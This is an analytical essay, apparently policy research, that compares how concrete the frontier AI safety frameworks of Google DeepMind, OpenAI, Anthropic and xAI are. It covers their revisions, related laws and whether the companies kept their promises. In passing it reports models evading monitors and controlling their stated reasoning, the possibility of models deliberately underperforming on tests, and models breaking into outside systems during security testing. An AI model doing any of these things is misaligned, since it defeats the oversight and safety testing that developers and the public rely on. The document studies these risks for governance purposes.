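Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) set a threshold for models that accelerate AI progress substantially "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0, published that September, kept "substantially" but removed the 2x example and replaced the years with "historical rates".

The cyberattack threshold changed in the same way. A model used to cross it by cutting the cost of serious attacks by "an order of magnitude or more" compared with the AI tools of 2024, for example from $1 million to $100,000. Now a model crosses it by providing "sufficient uplift" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", with no figure given.

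These definitions became less concrete on the five-part scheme, although Google DeepMind said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" them. The cyberattack commitment falls from 9 to 7, losing one point for the trigger and another because an unnamed "appropriate governance function" replaced three named councils. The commitment on AI research falls only from 6 to 5, because the twofold figure was an example and had never earned full marks.

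The new cyberattack threshold may be stricter, though. Google DeepMind now measures a model's help against a baseline of no generative AI, so help that 2024 models could already give also counts.

Version 3.0 also improved on version 2.0 by extending the requirement for a safety argument to large-scale internal use of models that speed up AI research, and by removing a loophole. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Version 3.0 drops that sentence, although the company can still take competitors' models into account when it judges a particular risk. Version 3.0 also drops a line saying that a response plan "may involve" putting development on hold, but that line was a weak commitment.

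Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April 2026, made subtler changes. Under the version from the previous September, a model that had crossed a threshold would pose an acceptable risk "if, for example," it met certain conditions. Version 3.1 removes "for example", which turns the illustrations into requirements. But the company had also promised that the framework "will be updated at least once a year", and now promises only that it "will be reviewed".

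The biggest gain in concreteness concerns AI systems that might undermine human control. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind described its whole approach to this risk as "illustrative only" and monitoring a model's reasoning as "one possible mitigation". Under version 3.1, once a model is stealthy enough and understands its situation well enough, the company "will carry out periodic residual risk assessments" and will apply extra safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable. The score rises from 3 to 5.

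*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a GovAI staff member, judges the update an improvement overall but calls the definition of this threshold "notably vague". It also criticises the new governance section for describing responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated" without specifying who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

Google does have internal groups it could name in its framework. In a separate report on its AI practices, Google (2026) explains that a Launch Review forum approves model releases and that an AGI Futures Council includes senior managers and members of Alphabet's board. Naming the forum in the framework would take very little effort and would restore the point Google lost for responsible party.

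### OpenAI's 2025 revision

Before April 2025, OpenAI said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the revised framework, the company would consider releasing high-risk models after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The revision mainly made the rule less strict. It also made the rule somewhat less clear, because the risk rating used to determine whether OpenAI could release a model, and now the company must also judge whether its safeguards are sufficient.

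### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic made the largest changes. Its old policy described levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under that policy, Anthropic would pause if it was about to reach a level without the required safeguards. Version 3.0 kept the safeguards already in place and reworked almost everything else.

Anthropic removed its general promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It now promises to delay development only in two situations, both of which depend on what its competitors are doing. In April it added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, but this was already true and doesn't commit it to anything.

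Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and could lower it if rivals didn't keep up. Now it starts from a lower level and will add stronger protections if rivals adopt them or if it has a clear lead.

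**Higher safety levels.** The old policy covered two levels beyond current capabilities, and the new one covers only the next. The most important commitment Anthropic dropped was to ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic had promised to reach that standard but had never clearly defined it. The nearest equivalent is now its recommendation that the industry adopt RAND's level 4, which is more specific but which Anthropic doesn't promise to meet.

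**AI research.** Anthropic's policy used to have two thresholds. A model crossed the first if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", and the second if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. If a model crossed the first, Anthropic had to produce an "affirmative case", a written argument that it had identified the main risks from misaligned models and reduced them to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 has only one threshold, close to the old second one, and does not require an affirmative case.

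Anthropic added sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings to the risks its policy covers, and split chemical and biological weapons into known and new types. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons and stopped mentioning cyberattacks, which it had listed as under assessment. According to GovAI, the policy does not explain the removals.

**Reports.** Anthropic introduced risk reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

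The "after" scores in the table are for the current version, 3.4.

| Subject | Before (version 2.2) | After | Scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Delay in two situations that depend on rivals | 8 → 6 |
| Safeguards against known weapons | ASL-3 protections | The same, whatever rivals do | 8 → 8 |
| Security against states | The undefined ASL-4 standard | A recommendation to the industry | 7 → 0 |
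| AI research | An affirmative case | Roadmap projects and risk reports | 7 → 6 |
| Reporting | Release of "key information" | A risk report every three to six months | 5 → 9 |

The score of 0 is harsh, but it follows from the scheme because a recommendation isn't a commitment. The score of 8 for the old promise to stop leaves out the policy's escape clause, which the scheme records separately. The argument that followed centred on that clause.

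### Why Anthropic changed course

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. It no longer wanted to promise the most expensive safeguards while its rivals carried on without them.

In 2023 Anthropic had already allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy considerably widened this exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. But the wider exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the pause commitment to be unconditional. Version 3.0 moved the condition to the introduction.

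The other reason is that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a high threshold, because declaring that it had could force the company to adopt very costly safeguards or stop work.

On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the first AI research threshold. It said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Rather than rely on that judgement alone, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

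A commitment that ties a definite, burdensome action to a vague trigger is unstable, because the people who decide whether the trigger has been met know what they will have to do if it has. Anthropic dealt with this by making the action less burdensome. It could also have made the trigger more precise or let somebody else judge it. There is still some incentive to decide that the new threshold hasn't been crossed, since crossing it can bring a mandatory outside review and, in some circumstances, a delay.

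### The dispute over the rewrite

Williams and Freund were at first "rather negative" about version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They argue that Anthropic had three options if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place: pause and fall behind, keep the promise on paper and use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last because they think a company should be honest about its constraints rather than retain commitments it won't follow. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause.

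They still see real losses. If Anthropic had broken an explicit promise to pause, it would have faced public scrutiny and perhaps intervention by regulators. A risk report that admits to an unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead won't cause the same reaction. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as getting board approval before it deploys models above a certain level. In March, they wrote that Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation if the problem is collective action. That criticism has been somewhat weaker since November, when Amodei proposed a legal waiting period for using new models in AI research.

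Others were more critical. The AI Safety Index reviewer who said the retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board" was worried about its effect on the rest of the industry. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the organisers cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, and that the signatories included both safety researchers and people who want faster AI development.

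The critics are right that the policy became less strict. Whether it also became less honest depends on how one reads the old footnote, and people still disagree about how firm the original commitment was. The old wording was clear but probably misleading as a guide to what Anthropic would do. The new wording is harder to apply, though it better shows how the company will think about its rivals.

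The evidence is mixed on whether other companies followed Anthropic. Google DeepMind added thresholds in its April update, while xAI removed the numbers from its June edition. Neither company's text shows that Anthropic's decision caused these changes. GovAI had hoped that others would copy the new risk reports, but Google DeepMind's April framework didn't include them.

### Anthropic's smaller amendments

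Anthropic has amended the policy four times since February.

Version 3.1 clarified the AI research threshold. Anthropic had written of compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or researchers' productivity. It confirmed that it meant the pace of progress. Researchers also need computing power, so doubling their productivity might speed up progress by much less. A model will therefore cross this threshold later than it would cross one based on productivity.

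Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to require outside reviews, which made the plan more concrete about who is responsible. In May, version 3.3 added a more detailed threshold for new biological weapons.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July, requires the company to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, instead of with all staff who have regular clearance. The new requirement is easier to check, but it covers fewer people than the old one did. The same version requires Anthropic to disclose where it has made redactions, which makes the public reports a little easier to judge.

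These edits continue a longer trend. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped two fixed figures for testing: the 1% of a model's computing power to be spent on drawing out its abilities, and the sixfold safety margin to be left before a threshold. It said that specific methods could become outdated and that the science wasn't mature enough to support a precise margin. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it reached the previous one. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Many of these decisions are defensible individually, but together they removed several facts that outsiders could have checked.

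### What the laws require

If competition keeps any one company from binding itself, the obvious remedy is a law that covers all of them. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to have a framework, and the European Union's code of practice requires one from companies that sign it. All three mostly let the company decide what goes in the framework.

| | Triggers | Roles | Dates | Status in December 2026 |
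| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | The company describes how it defines and assesses its own thresholds | The company describes its internal governance | Yearly review of the framework; 30 days to publish material changes; 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Measurable risk tiers, at least one of which the model hasn't reached | The company assigns responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks | Yearly assessment of the framework; 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm | Voluntary, but a recognised way to meet duties that began in August 2025 and that the Commission can enforce with fines since August 2026 |
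| New York, RAISE Act | The company publishes its own safety framework, much as in California | A state office oversees developers | 72 hours to report a safety incident | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

California's full set of duties applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security and internal use. Only the state's attorney general can seek fines, which go up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

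*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), explains the thinking behind California's SB 53. Developers hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check what they say. The report counts New York and Illinois (SB 315) among the states the law has inspired.

This modesty also has a political explanation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills failed while those that "mirror industrial practice" became law. Such laws will tend to be as vague as the practices they copy.

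The European code goes further by requiring risk tiers to be measurable, so defining a tier only as "substantial" shouldn't be enough. But the company still chooses the measure. METR (2025) wrote an example framework based mainly on the code and had to leave placeholder sections for a developer to fill in.

### Do fines for broken promises reward vague ones?

A law that holds companies to their published promises could lead them to make promises too vague to be worth anything. Suppose the town by the trout stream starts fining the factory whenever it breaks its own published plan. The owner's lawyer will probably suggest changing "will shut the line within thirty minutes" to "may shut the line as appropriate", and the factory can then leave the valve open all afternoon without breaking the plan.

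The size of this incentive depends on the fine:

expected fine = chance of a breach × chance that the state can prove it × size of the fine

In a hypothetical case, a developer has a 10% chance of breaching a promise in its framework, and a proven breach brings California's maximum fine of $1 million. If the state could prove 80% of breaches of a precise promise, the expected fine would be 0.10 × 0.80 × $1 million = $80,000. If it could prove only 10% of breaches of a vague promise, the expected fine would be $10,000. The vague promise lowers the expected fine by $70,000, which a developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every 75 minutes. The fine alone is therefore a weak reason to make a framework vaguer, although a public lawsuit would cost far more.

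The EU's AI Act, by contrast, allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, and on the same assumptions vagueness would save it $42 million. The comparison is loose because the Act's fines are for breaches of its own duties, and a company that breaks its own promise may or may not be breaching one of them.

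The usual reply is that a company can't make its whole plan vague, because these laws also require it to cover certain subjects. California can fine a developer for publishing no framework or one that leaves out a required subject.

xAI changed "would" to "may" in August 2025, and Google DeepMind removed its twofold figure on 22 September. California's governor didn't sign SB 53 until 29 September, so the law can't have caused either change directly. But both companies could anticipate it, and the European code had already come out in July.

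xAI's December edition is a better test, because the company wrote it to comply with SB 53. If fines encouraged vagueness straight away, the numerical limits should have disappeared then, and they didn't. If minimum contents prevented vagueness, some of the "may"s should have gone, and they didn't either. Instead xAI covered more subjects, such as internal use and audits, in much the same style as before. This is what the statute asks for. It requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and "we may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" does describe an approach.

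The June 2026 edition fits the pessimistic argument better. xAI dropped its limits after six months under California's law and about a month before the European Commission gained the power to fine. But there may be innocent explanations, since tests go out of date and xAI had said it might revise its list. xAI also signed the safety chapter of the European code, which lets companies publish a summary and show regulators the full version. Its June framework mentions "risk tiers" and thresholds without specifying them, so the numbers may still exist in an unpublished version. That would help regulators, but the public would have less to check than it did in 2025.

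Anthropic and OpenAI handled the legal risk another way, by each writing a separate document for regulators. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Anthropic says it wants to keep its Responsible Scaling Policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important and will meet other legal requirements elsewhere.

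Keeping separate compliance and voluntary documents could make plans more concrete, because a company that fears fines can put its cautious wording in the compliance document and stay ambitious in the voluntary one. But the state might then be able to enforce only the less interesting promises. The GovAI post on Google DeepMind calls the separation unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's decision to keep a single framework. California still has some power over the voluntary documents, because its law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risks.

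Courts have not yet shown how much this wording matters. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its models' break-in at Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state alleges the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case may not settle how enforceable vague frameworks are, because a court can decide whether safeguards were adequate without deciding what a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize" requires.

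The laws work best where they set a requirement themselves instead of relying on the company's wording. California's statute gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, and a company can't soften that deadline in its own plan. xAI's reporting promise rose from 3 to 7 mainly because the company agreed to follow deadlines of this kind. Legislators could do the same for other parts of a plan. They could let each company choose its capability thresholds, since the science there is unsettled, but require it to name the officer who decides whether a model has crossed one and to publish the decision within a fixed number of days. Singer and colleagues write that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be as it puts SB 53 into practice.

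## Do companies keep their concrete commitments?

There is little evidence on whether AI developers do what they promise. Nobody has a dataset for AI like the one Bingler and colleagues used to link vague climate promises to faster growth in emissions. There is one systematic study of pledges to the US government, and a few cases in which a deadline arrived or a company's model met a condition in its plan.

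### The White House commitments

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of weaknesses, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish reports on what their models can do.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the sixteen companies had done by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators taken from the White House text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers each scored all 480 items independently, with a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole team settled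 disagreements.

| Company | Share of indicators met |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each |
| Nine others, including IBM, Nvidia and Cohere | 37% to 53% |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies averaged 53%, with the July 2023 group at 69% and the September group at 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledges were closer to what the July group was already doing.

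Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where at least ten of the sixteen scored 0%. The study gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 23% in its results, because it scores Palantir 0% in one place and 100% in another. The next-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding people who report flaws, with eight companies scoring 0%. The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because half of the companies make no models that generate them, and most of those companies got full marks by default.

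Vague pledges were harder to score. The two raters agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreements. They call the 76% agreement substantial, but about 53% of the final scores were 1s, and two raters guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.51, which is only "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale.

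The pledge to work on "protecting children" shows how hard the commitments are to score. The White House text didn't define success, so Wang and colleagues had to choose a rule. They gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did things that worked against the pledge. Meta therefore got the point for its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

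This rule makes it hard to use the study to test whether companies keep specific promises better than vague ones. Companies appear to do worse on the specific ones. The commitment with the lowest average includes one of the more specific pledges, to limit access to model weights to staff whose jobs require it. The vaguer commitment that includes protecting children and "advancing privacy" averaged 55%. But a company can earn a point on a vague pledge by doing almost anything relevant, whereas a company with excellent security may score 0 because it has good reasons not to publish the details.

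The study also can't show that the pledges changed anyone's behaviour. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, for example, but companies with a product to sell would do that anyway.

### OpenAI's Astra and the halt clause

A company's own plan is a better test when it names a condition that is later met. This happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's model Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development.

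A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The commitment scores 6, like the halt clause for AI self-improvement, because "many" and "hardened" are just as open to dispute as that clause's wording.

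| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI reported |
| --- | --- |
| After the Hugging Face break-in in July | It paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks |
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and was pausing Astra work that fell short of new security controls |
| 18 August | Its largest planned training run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued |
| 28 August | It restarted the large run |
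| 1 September | Astra was Critical, and its safeguards were good enough for release |
| 3 September | It released Astra, with a system card |

On a strict reading, OpenAI did not do what it had promised, because it never stopped all development of Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause only for activities that did "not yet meet" the stronger controls.

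OpenAI has two reasonable defences. The first is that the halt clause may apply only after OpenAI formally decides that a model is Critical. On 7 August it had concluded only that Astra might be Critical, and it took another 25 days to decide that Astra was. On that reading, the clause didn't apply in August, and by September OpenAI could say that the safeguards were ready. The framework does require extra safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" the Critical level, and OpenAI added some.

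The other defence is that the halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards. The company listed new controls in the same post that announced the possible threshold, so it could argue that the halt ended immediately. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that safeguards for a model like Astra must "robustly prevent" criminals from using it for serious attacks and "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions that the model takes by itself. This partly specifies the safeguards, but it contains no figures, and OpenAI published it four days after the large training run restarted. OpenAI may have had a more detailed version internally by then.

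OpenAI's conduct fits its 2023 framework better than its 2025 one. The 2023 framework restricted work on Critical models, but the restriction "should not preclude safety-enhancing development". The 2025 halt clause has no such exception. In August, OpenAI kept smaller runs going, partly to test its safeguards, and moved safety research to the new secure systems first. This doesn't follow the clause as written, though it seems a sensible way to handle a dangerous model, and possibly a better one than stopping everything.

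Other duties applied as well, and they are not equally easy to check.

| What the framework required | What OpenAI reported | Can an outsider call it compliance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halt development until Critical safeguards are specified | A partial halt | No, because the answer depends on the reading |
| Sufficiently minimise the risk during development | Encrypted copies of the model, isolated systems, monitoring whenever Astra used tools | No, because OpenAI judges what is sufficient |
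| Sufficiently minimise the risk before release | More refusals, limited access to the strongest cyber functions, monitoring of users' tasks | No, for the same reason |
| Publish test results, reasoning and safeguards | A system card on the day of release | Yes, in the main |

The release decision shows how much depends on the word "sufficiently". In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get round its rules on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for the previous model, but about one in twelve still got past the model itself. OpenAI has further layers of filters behind the model. It also relied partly on monitoring to justify the release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to, and that it was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning.

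Well-informed people could disagree about whether these results show that the risk was low enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already raised this problem in 2025, arguing that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it didn't specify how much assurance safeguards must provide.

It is also unclear how much of OpenAI's caution came from the framework. The two-week training pause followed a different model's break-in at Hugging Face, so OpenAI would presumably have paused even without a threshold. The later measures are better evidence of the framework's influence. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that safeguards might interrupt customers' legitimate tasks. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious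 as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, the company was also preparing to go public. A company preparing to sell shares has reasons not to call its own product critically dangerous, although it may also want investors to hear how powerful the product is.

I would call this neither a broken promise nor a kept one. But because of the threshold, OpenAI said publicly what it had found and what it was doing about it, within a day of reaching its first conclusion.

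### Anthropic, Google and xAI in 2025

Anthropic faced a similar decision when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Its policy at the time required the ASL-3 safeguards for a model past its basic threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold but couldn't rule that out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. They included filters that block dangerous conversations and tighter security for the model's weights.

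Anthropic acted early, without waiting for proof, and met the ASL-3 security standard in force on the day of the release. But eight days before the release, the company had made that standard easier to meet than the version it had published two months before the release, by no longer requiring security to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders.

A company can sincerely report that a safeguard is in place and be wrong. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its filters for chemical and biological risks had had a gap for eleven months without the company noticing, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's risk report. Outsiders had no way of detecting the gap.

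Since then Anthropic has also made its filters less intrusive. Axios reported in September that Anthropic's updated models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often. This is consistent with the company's promise to keep its filters at least as robust as the first ones if they have become better at recognising harmless questions, but not if they now let more dangerous questions through. The 85% figure doesn't show which is the case.

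Under the White House commitments, Google promised to publish reports on all significant new models it released. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published a short model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, 22 days later on 16 April. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit.

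The White House pledge scores 6. Publishing a report is a definite act that everyone can see, but "significant" is open to interpretation and the pledge has no deadline. Google's explanation relied on both of these gaps. Wording such as "on the day a model becomes available to the public, under any label" would have prevented the dispute.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card, and published one on 20 August, six weeks later. Researchers at rival companies criticised it publicly. An adviser to xAI replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, which may well be true, but nobody outside could see the results. xAI had never signed the White House commitments. It had signed the Seoul ones, which ask for "public transparency" on how a company carries out its safety plans, except where that would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial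 information. This pledge scores about 3, and it is so loose that six weeks of silence may not have broken it.

xAI did miss a much clearer target. In February 2025 it said that it planned to release a revised version of its draft framework within three months. The new version appeared in August, more than three months late.

| Promise | Score | Falsifiable | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
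| Anthropic, a risk report every three to six months | 9 | Yes | Kept so far |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 safeguards for a model past the weapons threshold | 8 | No | Apparently kept, after Anthropic relaxed the standard |
| xAI, a revised framework within three months | 7 | Yes | More than three months late |
| OpenAI, a halt at the Critical level | 6 | No | A partial halt |
| Google, a report on each significant new model | 6 | No | 22 days after the first release |
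| xAI, public transparency about its safety plans | 3 | No | No model card for six weeks |

The commitment in the first row is the easiest to verify. Anthropic introduced risk reports with its rewritten policy on 24 February 2026 and published the second on 14 August, within the six-month limit. Checking the dates is enough to confirm that Anthropic met the deadline, but not to judge whether the report is any good.

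Six cases are too few to establish a correlation between concreteness and conduct. Even if companies had kept the three highest-scoring promises and broken the three lowest, keeping three of the six at random would produce the same pattern one time in 20, since there are 20 ways to choose three promises from six. The actual results are much less clear, because one of the two falsifiable promises was broken and several outcomes depend on how one reads the text. The cases also aren't a fair sample of everything the companies promised, since they became well known partly because people argued about them.

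At Seoul, twenty companies promised to publish a safety framework by a fixed date, and six still haven't. Anthropic, by contrast, has met or nearly met most of the goals in its roadmap that have come due. A clear deadline evidently doesn't ensure that a company keeps its promise, but it does let other people see when the company hasn't, which they mostly can't do with the vaguer promises in the table.

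### What outside reviewers add

Outsiders can check when a company published a document, but only someone with access can inspect a filter or read an unpublished test. METR has now reviewed parts of both of Anthropic's risk reports.

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses a chain of eight claims to argue that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Later claims are that severe misalignment is unlikely to have escaped notice, and that if it had, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm.

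For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards or to Anthropic's efforts to train the models well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

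That answer is more useful than "low" by itself, since a risk that is low because the models are weak will rise as they improve, even if Anthropic keeps every safeguard it has. A reader of the public report could not easily have worked this out, because Anthropic had removed some of the relevant material. After seeing examples that appeared only in the internal version, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

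Anthropic's February risk report argued that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR judged in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had kept its promise to publish a risk report, so an outsider using only the five-part scheme would have recorded a success.

A reviewer can also question whether a trigger has been met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR could not settle the question even with extensive private data, as with its assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up.

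Even preparing for a review can uncover an incident that a company missed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 test records, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, staff found a fourth incident in a set of records that the search had missed. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned roughly 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

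The terms of a review affect how far the public can rely on it. For the October review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions. For the November review, Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR had the right to disclose whether it had done so and whether any findings depended on the missing parts, so readers could tell if something important was absent. Both reviews are critical in tone, which is also some reassurance, since a company that used its veto to protect its image would probably have used it on these.

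### Objections to valuing concreteness

Exact thresholds can make a company seem to understand its risks better than it does. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, argues this about five frameworks that were current or recent in early 2025. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that is deeply pessimistic about advanced AI, but they speak only for themselves.

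They insert the words that companies left out. Where Google DeepMind writes about models that "pose risks of severe harm", they add "we assess to" before "pose". The addition matters because tests can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. The testers may not have found the right prompt, or the model may have deliberately underperformed.

A hypothetical example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 30 of every 100 new models have a certain dangerous ability, and a developer's tests catch 80% of those models, with no false alarms. The tests catch 24 models and miss 6, so 76 pass. A framework that treats all 76 as safe is perfectly clear, but it is wrong about 6 of them, or about 8%. It also doesn't account for dangers that nobody thought to test for, which worry Collman and colleagues even more.

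The five-part scheme is open to this criticism because it gives xAI's limit of 1 wrong answer in 20 full marks as a trigger, whether or not the test detects what it is meant to. Full marks show only that people could agree on whether a model had passed.

Collman and colleagues still want more concrete plans. They ask developers to publish their estimate of the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards, the rate at which their tests miss dangers, and the risk they are willing to accept. They would rather have a number that is "itself a guess" than none, because other people can criticise a guess and the company can update it. The sensible response to false precision is therefore to quantify the uncertainty too. Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in August 2026 took a step in this direction when they acted because they "could not rule out" a dangerous ability, but neither said how sure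 it would have to be to rule one out. A developer could promise to apply its strongest safeguards unless it estimated the chance of a dangerous ability at below 1%, and to publish its estimate each time.

Companies may also choose promises that are easy to keep. If outsiders reward concreteness, a developer can promise a policy paper by a set date and stay vague about when it would stop training. There are already signs of this. The only falsifiable goals in Anthropic's roadmap are policy documents. In the White House study, all sixteen companies got the point for joining a forum to share information, because they belonged to the same government consortium, but only two got the point for sharing private information with the government.

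Companies can also drop difficult promises. Anthropic said in its original policy that it would manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause. Collman and colleagues found that this promise was gone by March 2025, and that no other framework they examined had contained anything like it.

The five-part scheme addresses part of this problem by requiring scorers to choose the important commitments before scoring any. A developer that says nothing definite about halting then scores badly on halting, even if it has promised to hold many workshops. It also helps if someone other than the company writes the promise, as the White House did and as California's attorney general did in the memorandum with OpenAI. But shared promises don't fit every company. Wang and colleagues point out that the pledge on protecting model weights made little sense for signatories that mostly don't develop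 models, and they recommend writing separate commitments for different kinds of company.

The remaining objection is that companies may follow good practices they never write down. Much of what OpenAI did in August 2026 went beyond its 2025 framework, which did not call for pausing training for two weeks after a break-in or aiming for an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors finding suspicious behaviour. A rater who had read only the framework would have underestimated the company. The same may be true of firms that scored 0% on security in the White House study.

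This is a good reason not to treat a low score as proof of bad conduct. It is a weaker reason to accept unwritten practices, because outsiders can't see when a company stops following them. OpenAI disclosed only after the break-in that its monitoring had not covered all the training and internal use in which models could operate tools. Companies can often publish more than they do without helping an attacker. For each of the security indicators in the White House study, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the others could do the same. Where publishing the details would be dangerous, a company can show them to a reviewer and publish the reviewer's conclusions.
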